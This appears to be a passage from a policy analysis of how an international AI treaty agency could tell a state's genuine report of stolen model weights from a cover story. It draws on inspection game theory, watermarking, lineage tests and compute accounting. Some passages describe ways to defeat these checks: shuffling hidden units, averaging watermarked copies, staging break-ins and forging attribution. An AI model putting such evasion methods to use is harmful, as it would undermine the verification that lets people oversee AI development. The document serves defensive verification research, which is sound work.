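Game theorists have studied how inspections deter cheating since the early 1960s. In a simple version from Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, a state gains *d* if it cheats undetected, loses *b* if inspectors catch it, and gets zero if it complies. If β is its chance of escaping detection, it will comply when:

β < b ÷ (b + d)

Suppose a state gains 10 from a secret adaptation that goes undetected and loses 30 if it is caught. Cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of escaping detection is above a threshold of 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75, so the state complies if it has more than a 25% chance of being caught. If the real chance of being caught is 40%, silent cheating has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6, and the state is better off complying.

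A theft claim changes the calculation because the state may escape punishment even after somebody finds a trace. Suppose the state waits until a trace is found, then blames a thief and loses 1 through embarrassment. If the agency accepts the claim half the time, the chance of punishment falls from 40% to 20%. The expected payoff is now 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 − 0.4 × 1 = +1.6, so the state gains by cheating. It no longer gains if the agency accepts no more than 40% of such claims.

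If the chance of finding a trace were only 20%, silent cheating would already have a payoff of +2, so the treaty would fail even if the state had no cover story. False theft reports are therefore a problem mostly for treaties with fairly good detection.

### Committing to inspect, and the cost of false alarms

Avenhaus also considers inspections that sometimes raise false alarms about an innocent state. False alarms harm both sides, so an inspector who expects the state to comply would prefer not to inspect. The state would then have a reason to cheat, and full compliance is no longer a stable outcome. Avenhaus's solution is for the inspector to announce a policy in advance and credibly commit to it. This is an argument for an AI treaty to make inspections automatic after a theft report. If the agency's members could vote on each inspection, a state might hope that its friends would block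 one.

*Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) models a state that can cheat more than once. In the model, a state facing a committed inspector acts legally as long as inspections remain. If a treaty gave the agency a fixed number of inspections a year, this effect would end once the agency had used them up.

False alarms make compliance less attractive. If a complying state in the example had a 10% chance of a false accusation that lowered its payoff by 10, its expected payoff would fall from 0 to −1, and the chance of being caught would have to exceed 27.5% to deter it from cheating. Avenhaus and Krieger (2011) conclude in *Unannounced Interim Inspections* that inspectors at nuclear plants can ignore false alarms when planning their visits, because the expected harm from an alarm is small compared with what is at stake. That probably does not apply to theft reports. Clearing up a false alarm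 at a plant usually means measuring again, but a government wrongly accused of inventing a theft could face months of dispute and foreign inspectors inside its leading AI company.

More frequent visits would also help less than they do at a nuclear plant. In these models, the gain from cheating grows with the time until detection. If inspections never missed cheating or raised false alarms, two surprise visits during the year would reduce the penalty needed for deterrence to a third of the full year's gain. But this result depends on a thorough year-end inspection that is certain to find any cheating. That is a reasonable assumption for a missing fuel assembly, but no inspection is certain to find a copy of a file.

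The agency may also detect cheating too late to stop it. *Timely inspection and deterrence* analyses agreements with a "critical time", the longest that cheating can go undetected before the agreement fails in its purpose. For copied weights, that could be hours. Daley writes that detecting a forbidden training run after somebody has copied the model provides "information, not a warning". The agency would have to deter a state mainly with the prospect of being caught later, and a believable excuse would seriously weaken that deterrent.

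### Three ways to treat a state that reports

A treaty could excuse a state that reports a theft, presume it guilty, or keep it answerable for its own conduct and open to inspection. The rule has to discourage false reports without discouraging honest ones. The percentages below are illustrative. Suppose an honest victim also loses 1 by reporting. If it keeps quiet, it has a 20% chance of being exposed and would then lose 10, so its expected loss is 2.

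| Rule | False claims that end in punishment | Expected payoff from cheating | Honest victims wrongly punished | Expected payoff from an honest report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excuse the reporter | 0% | +9.6 | 0% | −1 |
| Presume guilt | 100% | −6.4 | 50% | −16 |
| Keep it answerable and open to inspection | 75% | −2.4 | 2% | −1.6 |

Excusing the reporter suits honest victims but makes cheating almost as rewarding as it would be without monitoring. Presuming guilt deters cheating, but an honest victim would rather hide a real theft and accept an expected loss of 2 than report it and risk a loss of 16. The agency would then lose the warnings that the reporting duty is meant to produce.

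The third rule, which the treaty sketch adopts, works better. The 75% figure assumes that half the traces are military systems in the state's own hands, which a theft would not excuse, and that inspectors detect half the false claims about the rest. Cheating then has a negative payoff, and an honest report is still better than silence. The agency would need to be able to inspect whether or not it believed the state.

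The Chemical Weapons Convention provides a precedent for inspections that do not depend on consent. One member can request a *challenge inspection* of another. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) reports that the inspection can start within 12 hours of notification and that the inspected state may not refuse it. The value of this right depends on the response to a state that obstructs inspectors. When Syria failed to comply with inspections under the convention, it lost some of its rights as a member, a mild penalty for a government that had used chemical weapons.

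Daley suggests graduated consequences for breaches, such as closer inspection or the loss of market access. Closer inspection suits a doubtful theft claim because it harms a cheat more than an honest victim. It can still harm the victim, since inspectors may learn secrets unrelated to the theft. If that raised the harm from honest reporting from 1 to more than 2, even a victim certain to clear its name would not report the theft.

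Leniency makes more sense for a state that confesses. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, find that encouraging offenders to report themselves saves the cost of detecting them and replaces an uncertain punishment with a certain one. Their argument covers people who report their own acts, so it doesn't support excusing a state that blames somebody else. Leniency could help a new government that discovers its predecessor's secret copy. Under the third rule, a fixed penalty of 2 for confessing and giving up the model would be better for the state than the expected loss of 2.4 from continuing to hide it, but still worse than never having cheated.

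A theft loophole could cause harm even if no state ever used it. Baker (2023) argues in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that weak verification gives states a reason to cheat pre-emptively, because each fears that the others will. A government that expected its rivals to conceal military adaptations with false theft reports might adapt its own models for military use first.

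The third rule depends on how well inspectors can tell false claims from real thefts. With the payoffs used here, inspectors would have to expose at least 60% of false claims and wrongly blame fewer than one in 30 honest victims. The limit on wrongful blame is stricter because a government that has lost a model can usually choose not to report the loss.

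## What evidence could tell a real theft from a false report?

A state may report that thieves copied a declared model, while the agency suspects that the state's own defence ministry made the copy. Evidence can help distinguish these explanations only if it is more likely under one than the other. Inspectors would learn little from finding that logs had been deleted, for example, because a thief and the ministry would both want to delete them.

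Inspectors also have to ask who could have shaped the evidence. North Korea could not alter the americium in its plutonium, which indicates when the plutonium was separated, but model weights contain nothing comparable that shows their age. Much of the evidence about a copied model would be records kept by companies that the reporting state controls or can pressure.

| Evidence | What it can show | Could the reporting state shape it? |
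|---|---|---|
| Access logs whose hashes the agency holds | Who opened the weights, and when | Only before the company sends the hash |
| Traces of an intrusion | That somebody broke in | Yes, by staging a break-in |
| A mark unique to each copy | Which copy leaked | Yes, if it can get an unmarked copy |
| Lineage tests | Whether two models share an ancestor | Partly, by disguising or withholding a model |
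| Compute records | Unexplained work on the state's own chips | Partly, by using undeclared chips |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | What staff know | Partly, by coaching or threatening them |
| Other states' intelligence | Activity that the state tried to hide | Hardly, but the accuser could |

### Logs fixed before the event

The treaty sketched earlier would have the agency hold regular hashes of each company's access logs. A company could compute one every hour from that hour's entries and the previous hash, so that each hash depended on everything before it. If somebody later changed an entry from March, hashes recomputed from that hour onwards would not match the agency's copies. The hashes would not reveal the entries, and a year of them, at 32 bytes each, would take up about 280 kilobytes.

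Inspectors can then compare the government's story with log entries it can no longer edit. Suppose the government says a thief took the weights on 12 April. A full copy sent to an unfamiliar address that night, under an engineer's stolen password, would make a real theft more likely. A copy made by an account belonging to a government liaison office would make a false report more likely. If the logs show only approved jobs, either the thief avoided the logging system or the story is wrong.

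The hashes prove only that nobody has changed the entries since the company sent them. A ministry that planned ahead could have its copy logged as a routine backup, or move it by a route the logging system did not cover. Committed logs are therefore most useful against a state that decides to blame a thief only after inspectors find an anomaly, which is also when a false claim is most tempting.

### Traces of a break-in

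Investigators of a suspected theft look for malicious software, misused passwords and connections to unfamiliar servers. Such traces are only moderate evidence of a real theft, because a skilled foreign service may leave few and a state with its own hackers can fake convincing ones. Such a state could even order its intelligence service to break into the company from rented servers abroad. The company's staff would then honestly describe a real intrusion without knowing who was behind it.

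Investigators link an attack to a government through reused code, shared servers, working hours and choice of targets, most of which an impostor can imitate. The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained features associated with North Korean hackers, but researchers found that these features had been forged. In 2020 the United States charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. A government filing a false theft report would have an easier task, because it wouldn't need to frame anyone in particular.

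Evidence from other countries is harder to stage. If the servers used in the reported theft had attacked companies in three other countries a month earlier, a state that invented the theft would have had to carry out those attacks too. Foreign hosting companies may have records of a large transfer. Inspectors should also check how far the intruder got, since a break-in that stopped at the email server does not support a claim that the weights were stolen.

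### A different mark in every copy

A developer can mark each copy of a model by making small changes to its weights that encode a different number for each copy but barely affect the model's answers. *ZK-Trace* (2026), a paper on tracing leaks among organisations that train a model together, distinguishes proving who owns a model from identifying which recipient leaked it. A mark shared by every copy can prove ownership but can't identify the leaker.

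Suppose the register lists copies at two data centres, a backup site and a government testing laboratory, each with its own mark, and the state reports that thieves took the backup. If a model later found on a militia's server carries the mark of the laboratory's copy, the reported theft does not explain it. Finding the backup's mark would be consistent with the state's report but would barely support it, because the state could have copied the same backup.

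Someone with several copies can try to blur the marks by averaging the weights. If one copy carries the code 01101 and another 00111, the average still shows the digits on which they agree (the first, third and fifth) and gives halfway values for the other two. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) uses such halfway values to identify which copies were averaged, though the developer needs more room for codes as the number of licensees grows. *BlackCATT* (2026) warns that a participant in shared training could also avoid the marks by stealing an earlier, slightly worse copy from before they were fully embedded.

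Further training can also damage a mark. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) cites a survey of image-classifier watermarks by Lukas and colleagues, who found none that reliably survived both further training and pruning (the removal of less important weights). In the newer licensee scheme's own tests, though, the owner could still read the mark after an attempt to train it away.

A state has an advantage over an ordinary thief, because an unmarked original exists before the developer marks anything. The agency would have to supervise the marking and make sure nobody kept the original. It would also need a separate hash for each copy, because the marks make the files differ.

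### How a lineage test compares two models

A *lineage test* is a statistical test of whether one model descends from another. Inspectors could use one on a suspicious model even if nobody had marked it and further training had changed its hash.

The test works because training starts from random numbers. If a laboratory starts from somebody else's finished weights, much of their pattern survives in the new model. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, look for this pattern in the order of a layer's *hidden units*, the small calculations whose results the layer combines. Their order has no effect on the model's answers, so it is an accident of the random start. The test has three steps:

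1. It pairs each hidden unit in a layer of one model with the most similar unit in the same layer of the other.
2. It checks whether the pairs line up, with unit 1 matching unit 1, unit 2 matching unit 2 and so on.
3. It combines the results from all the layers into a *p-value*, the chance of so close a match if the models were unrelated.

In a layer with five units, a descendant's units would typically match the original's in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, while an unrelated model's would match in an order such as 4, 1, 5, 3, 2. The correct order would occur by chance once in 120 tries. The smallest Llama 2 model has 11,008 such units in each of 32 layers, so chance is not a realistic explanation for a close match.

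Zhu and colleagues tried the method on 21 openly available models with the same architecture, which make 210 pairs. The test identified all 69 pairs that public documentation showed were related, with p-values too small for the computer to represent. Comparisons of Llama 2 with four unrelated models gave p-values between 0.16 and 0.60, which are no significant evidence of a relationship. Comparing the models' answers worked much worse. CodeLlama descends from Llama 2, but two independently trained models gave answers more like Llama 2's than CodeLlama did.

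The test also works well after further training. Llemma, a descendant of Llama 2, was trained on another 750 billion tokens, equal to 37.5% of Llama 2's original total, and the test still linked the two. The military adaptation described in the first section added only 0.005% to the original number of tokens. Descendants can also be identified when the new data is very different from the old. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) describes continuing one model's training on children's stories and on computer code. Its method identified the true descendant both times, while the other methods it tested mostly tracked how similar the data was.

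### Can a state disguise the model?

A state that knows about the basic test can defeat it by shuffling the hidden units after the adaptation, which leaves the model's answers unchanged. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test. In many language models, two sets of weights feed each hidden unit, and a shuffle probably has to reorder both sets the same way to preserve the answers. The second test pairs up the units using each set separately and checks whether the two pairings agree.

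The second test gave values close to zero for every related pair of models and spread-out values for the 141 unrelated pairs. It still worked when the researchers replaced individual layers with newly trained ones. However, its values are not exact p-values. When the researchers trained two models on the same data from different random starts, the test gave 0.027 at one of four stages, which would have been a false match at a 5% threshold. An agency could use a far stricter threshold, because the values for related models are much smaller.

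Thakur and Khoury's test gives a score near 1 for closely related models and near 0 for unrelated ones, and neither shuffling nor rescaling a model's units changes the score. Two lightly adapted versions of Llama 2 scored above 0.99 and CodeLlama scored 0.336, while none of seven unrelated models scored above 0.0004. But when the researchers attacked the test on small networks, they could lower a descendant's score to the threshold for unrelated models while losing only 1.5% in performance. Pushing the score reliably below the threshold reduced performance by 12%, and an army might accept either loss.

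The formal guarantee is also weaker than these scores suggest. The test compares a suspect with *n* unrelated models of the same design, and the lowest false-match rate it can guarantee is 1 ÷ (*n* + 1). With seven comparison models, that is one in eight, and guaranteeing one in a thousand would take 999. If a closed model has a unique design, there may be no unrelated models to compare it with. Zhu and colleagues' basic test avoids this problem because it needs only the two models in question.

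A state could also blend the declared model with an openly available one. Most blending methods take a weighted average of the parent models' weights. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) therefore estimates each candidate parent's share by finding the mix that best fits a sample of the blended model's weights. For one published blend, the estimates were within 0.011 of the true proportions. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) addresses the same problem by listing all of a model's likely sources at a chosen confidence level.

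The weight-based tests can't detect distillation, because it copies no weights. Inspectors must also avoid mistaking similar training methods for copied weights. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) compared more than 110 pairs of models and found that those from the same series have similar patterns in their weights even when they differ in size. If a ministry trained a model from scratch using a company's methods, the result might resemble the company's models without containing any copied weights.

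### When inspectors can only ask questions

Inspectors may be able to query a military system without being allowed to open its files. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) used only queries to test whether one model was derived from another. They gave a suspect model random prompts and counted how often its next token matched the possible parent's and how often it matched that of each of several unrelated *control models*. They then checked whether the possible parent matched significantly more often than any of the controls.

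For example, if the suspect model agrees with the declared model on 620 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 500, the gap is 120. Chance would typically shift the gap by about 22, so it is very unlikely to explain a gap of 120.

On two collections totaling more than 600 models, 90–95% of the test's positive findings were correct, and it found 80–90% of the true descendants. With more prompts, the test found more descendants but also made more false matches, because it began to pick up weak resemblances between unrelated models. Its matches were almost never wrong when the researchers named the suspected parent in advance, as the agency could after a theft report.

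Poorly chosen controls could lead to false matches between military models. With four randomly chosen controls, only 55% of positive findings were correct in one collection, and fewer than 10% in the other, which included many specialised models. Two unrelated military models might often agree simply because both had learned military language. Suitable controls would be other countries' military models, which armies are unlikely to share. The study also assumed that nobody was trying to evade the test.

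*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a subtler trace. A model memorizes text from late in its training slightly better than text from early on. If a suspect model predicts the declared model's later training text better than the earlier text, it probably descends from that model. The effect is tiny but detectable over many examples. The p-value was at most one in 100 million for all but six of the more than 40 descendants tested.

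This test needs the developer's record of the order in which it used its training data, which the reporting state could withhold or forge. The test's guarantee against false matches holds only if that order is independent of the suspect model. Otherwise, a dishonest developer could inspect a rival's model and invent an order to fit it. To prevent this, the developer should give the agency a hash of the real order when it declares the weights.

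Intercepted text is weaker evidence. One version of the training-order test needs several hundred thousand tokens. Another needs only a few hundred, but the developer must repeat the last part of training several times with the data in a different order. For the model in the first section, repeating the last 1% once would take 64 processors about 54 days. Tests based on writing style can fail badly. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) found that a model continuing another model's conversation picks up the other model's style. Some tests calibrated on fresh conversations then flagged honest models in up to 100% of long conversations.

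### Descent does not identify the copier

Zhu and colleagues' test also confirmed that the leaked "Miqu" model was related to Llama 2. The test could not have shown who leaked the files. That information came from the head of Mistral. Likewise, a match between a militia's model and a declared one shows that somebody copied the weights, but not whether they were stolen or the ministry secretly transferred them.

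These weight-based tests can show that two models are related, but not whether one came from the other. The declared model and the military one would match even if they were built separately from the same openly available weights. To infer whether the military model came from the declared one, inspectors would need to compare both with those original weights. If the military model is much closer to the declared model than to the original weights, it probably came from the declared model.

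Where the model is found matters more. If a confirmed descendant is found in the reporting state's own army, the state would be breaching the treaty sketched earlier, whoever made the first copy. The agency could also check which version was copied, if it has kept signatures of successive checkpoints. If the state reports that thieves took the March version, but the military system is closest to a checkpoint from September, the reported theft cannot explain that copy. Thakur and Khoury found that their score falls as models become more distantly related, which suggests that this kind of dating could work, but nobody appears to have tested it for this purpose.

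The agency could hold a fingerprint of the model instead of the full weights. Bin Adil and Aamir's fingerprint of a 7-billion-parameter model is about 1.5 megabytes. Inspectors should compute the fingerprint themselves from the file whose hash is in the register, since a state could otherwise supply the fingerprint of a different model.

A state could also misuse a lineage test to accuse a rival of holding its stolen model. *FIT-Print* (2025) describes how a dishonest developer can register a fingerprint designed to match other people's independently trained models. A timestamp on the registration prevents the developer from inventing the fingerprint afterwards, but not from preparing one that will match many future models.

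A public dispute in 2025 shows why a neutral tester matters. An anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in Huawei's Pangu model and those in Alibaba's Qwen, compared with roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied that Pangu came from Qwen. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, the group's analysis was later removed from the internet, and no neutral party could repeat it.

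### Unexplained work on the state's own chips

An outside thief would normally adapt a stolen model on their own computers. Unexplained work on the reporting state's clusters is therefore evidence that the report is false, and can show where the adaptation took place. Inspectors could look for such work with the chip-time balance described earlier. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests measuring the chips' activity with devices the operator does not control, such as power meters, and rerunning some of the declared jobs on computers that both sides trust.

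The same paper covers projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Even 1,000 chips running for 60 days provide 1.44 million chip-hours, about 3,500 times what the adaptation in the first section needed. As shown earlier, the balance would not detect a job as small as that adaptation.

An adaptation 100 times as large would need 41,600 chip-hours. If the ministry did it in a day at a data centre with 10,000 chips and a daily uncertainty of about 6,000 chip-hours, it would stand out. Spread over 30 days, it would add about 1,400 chip-hours a day. If the daily errors were independent, they would add up to about 33,000 chip-hours over the month, and the job would be only 1.3 times that. If the inspectors' estimate were wrong in the same direction every day, the error could reach 180,000 chip-hours and hide the job.

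A ministry could also use 64 chips that it never declared, so a clean compute record is weak evidence of innocence when the job is small. An unexplained surplus is more informative, but it could still come from a failed job, an inefficient program or an unrelated secret project.

### Inspectors, staff and spies

Inspectors at the company can check whether the physical evidence fits the story, for example by comparing badge records with the time somebody supposedly removed a drive. They can also interview engineers separately about how they discovered the theft. A real discovery usually leaves a confused trail of messages and wrong guesses, which is difficult to invent consistently. Accounts suggest a false report if they conflict on important points or all repeat the same prepared version. But honest employees forget things, and staff who don't know the ministry has a copy can sincerely support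 the government's story.

The smaller the project, the less likely it is that someone will report it. If each person involved had an independent 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, a project with 500 people would almost certainly be reported that year, while a project with ten would have an 18% chance of being reported. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls their effectiveness unclear because it depends on the number of accomplices, how loyal they are and how well they lie. The more cautious view seems right for a small adaptation by a military unit.

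Other states may hold intercepted messages or have a source inside the ministry. Such intelligence could be the best evidence of who made a copy, and the reporting state cannot easily influence it. But an intelligence service may refuse to reveal how it got the information, and its government may be a rival of the reporting state with a reason to accuse it. In the NUMEC case, outsiders still cannot examine the CIA's samples from Dimona. The agency should give little weight to a claim whose basis it cannot inspect, but it can use the claim to decide where to look.

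Military sites are the hardest to inspect, because even an innocent ministry has secrets to protect. One compromise is to run a lineage test inside a sealed computer that reveals only the score. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes processors that run only code both sides have approved and show neither side the other's data, though it warns that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a determined state. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the ministry had supplied the model it uses, because a harmless substitute would pass the test.

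### Combining the evidence

Bayes' rule shows how separate pieces of evidence can change a probability:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the report is false ÷ chance if the theft is real)

Suppose the agency starts with a 20% probability that the report is false, or odds of 1 to 4. Inspectors find traces of an intrusion, which they would expect after 90% of real thefts and 30% of false reports. They then find unexplained compute on a state cluster, which they would expect after 5% of real thefts and 50% of false reports.

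| Stage | Calculation | Odds that the report is false | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the inspection | 1 ÷ 4 | 0.25 | 20% |
| After the intrusion traces | 0.25 × (30 ÷ 90) | 0.083 | 8% |
| After the unexplained compute | 0.083 × (50 ÷ 5) | 0.83 | 45% |

The starting probability is a judgement, and past cases are little help in choosing it because there is no proven case of an invented theft. The same evidence would raise a starting probability of 5% to 15%, and one of 50% to 77%. The agency should publish the range, or governments will suspect it of choosing the starting point to get the answer it wanted.

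Inspectors can multiply the ratios only if the pieces of evidence are independent of each other, both when the theft is real and when the report is false. A state that secretly trains a model on its own cluster may also be more likely to stage a break-in. If such states staged break-ins so well that inspectors found traces as often as after a real theft, the traces would no longer favour either explanation. The odds would then be 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, a probability of 71%.

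A link between the two findings can also help the state. Intruders who steal a model might run it on the victim's own machines before leaving. If that raised the chance of finding unexplained compute after such a theft from 5% to 25%, the finding would be only twice as likely after a false report as after a real theft. The odds would then be 0.17, a probability of 14%.

Counting the same evidence twice causes a similar error. If three security firms examined the same log and each reported an intrusion, an analyst who treated their reports as independent would divide the odds by three for each one. The analyst would end up with a probability of 8% instead of 45%, although the second and third reports added almost nothing to the first.

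### What the agency could conclude at 45%

If the probability of a false report is 45%, a real theft is still slightly more likely. An agency that accused the state would be wrong in 55% of such cases, and one that cleared it would be wrong in 45%. The evidence against the state falls short even of the usual civil standard in English and American courts, that a claim is more likely true than not. For charges of exceptional gravity against a state, the International Court of Justice required "fully conclusive" evidence in its 2007 judgment on genocide in Bosnia.

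The agency could properly find that it cannot verify the state's account, just as the IAEA's Board can make that finding about missing nuclear material without proving a diversion. The finding could justify closer inspection, but not a penalty for lying. Bin Adil and Aamir's software takes a similar approach because they regard a false accusation as its worst error. It reports a match only at 90% or above and calls anything from 50% to 90% unresolved. It made no false matches in 107 comparisons, but its true false-match rate could still be nearly 3%, so a treaty agency would want much more testing before relying on such a tool.

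Inspectors would need new evidence about 23 times more likely if the report was false than if the theft was real to be 95% confident that the report was false. They would need evidence about 16 times more likely if the theft was real to lower the probability of a false report to 5%. The testing laboratory's mark in a model found abroad might support an accusation. Independent foreign records of the thief moving and selling the files might clear the state of inventing the theft, though the ministry could still have made its own copy.

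The agency could also ask to run a sealed lineage test on the ministry's models. If the ministry refused, the agency would have to estimate how often an innocent ministry would refuse too. An innocent ministry with a laboratory full of unrelated military secrets may refuse almost as often as a guilty one, in which case the refusal would barely change the 45%.
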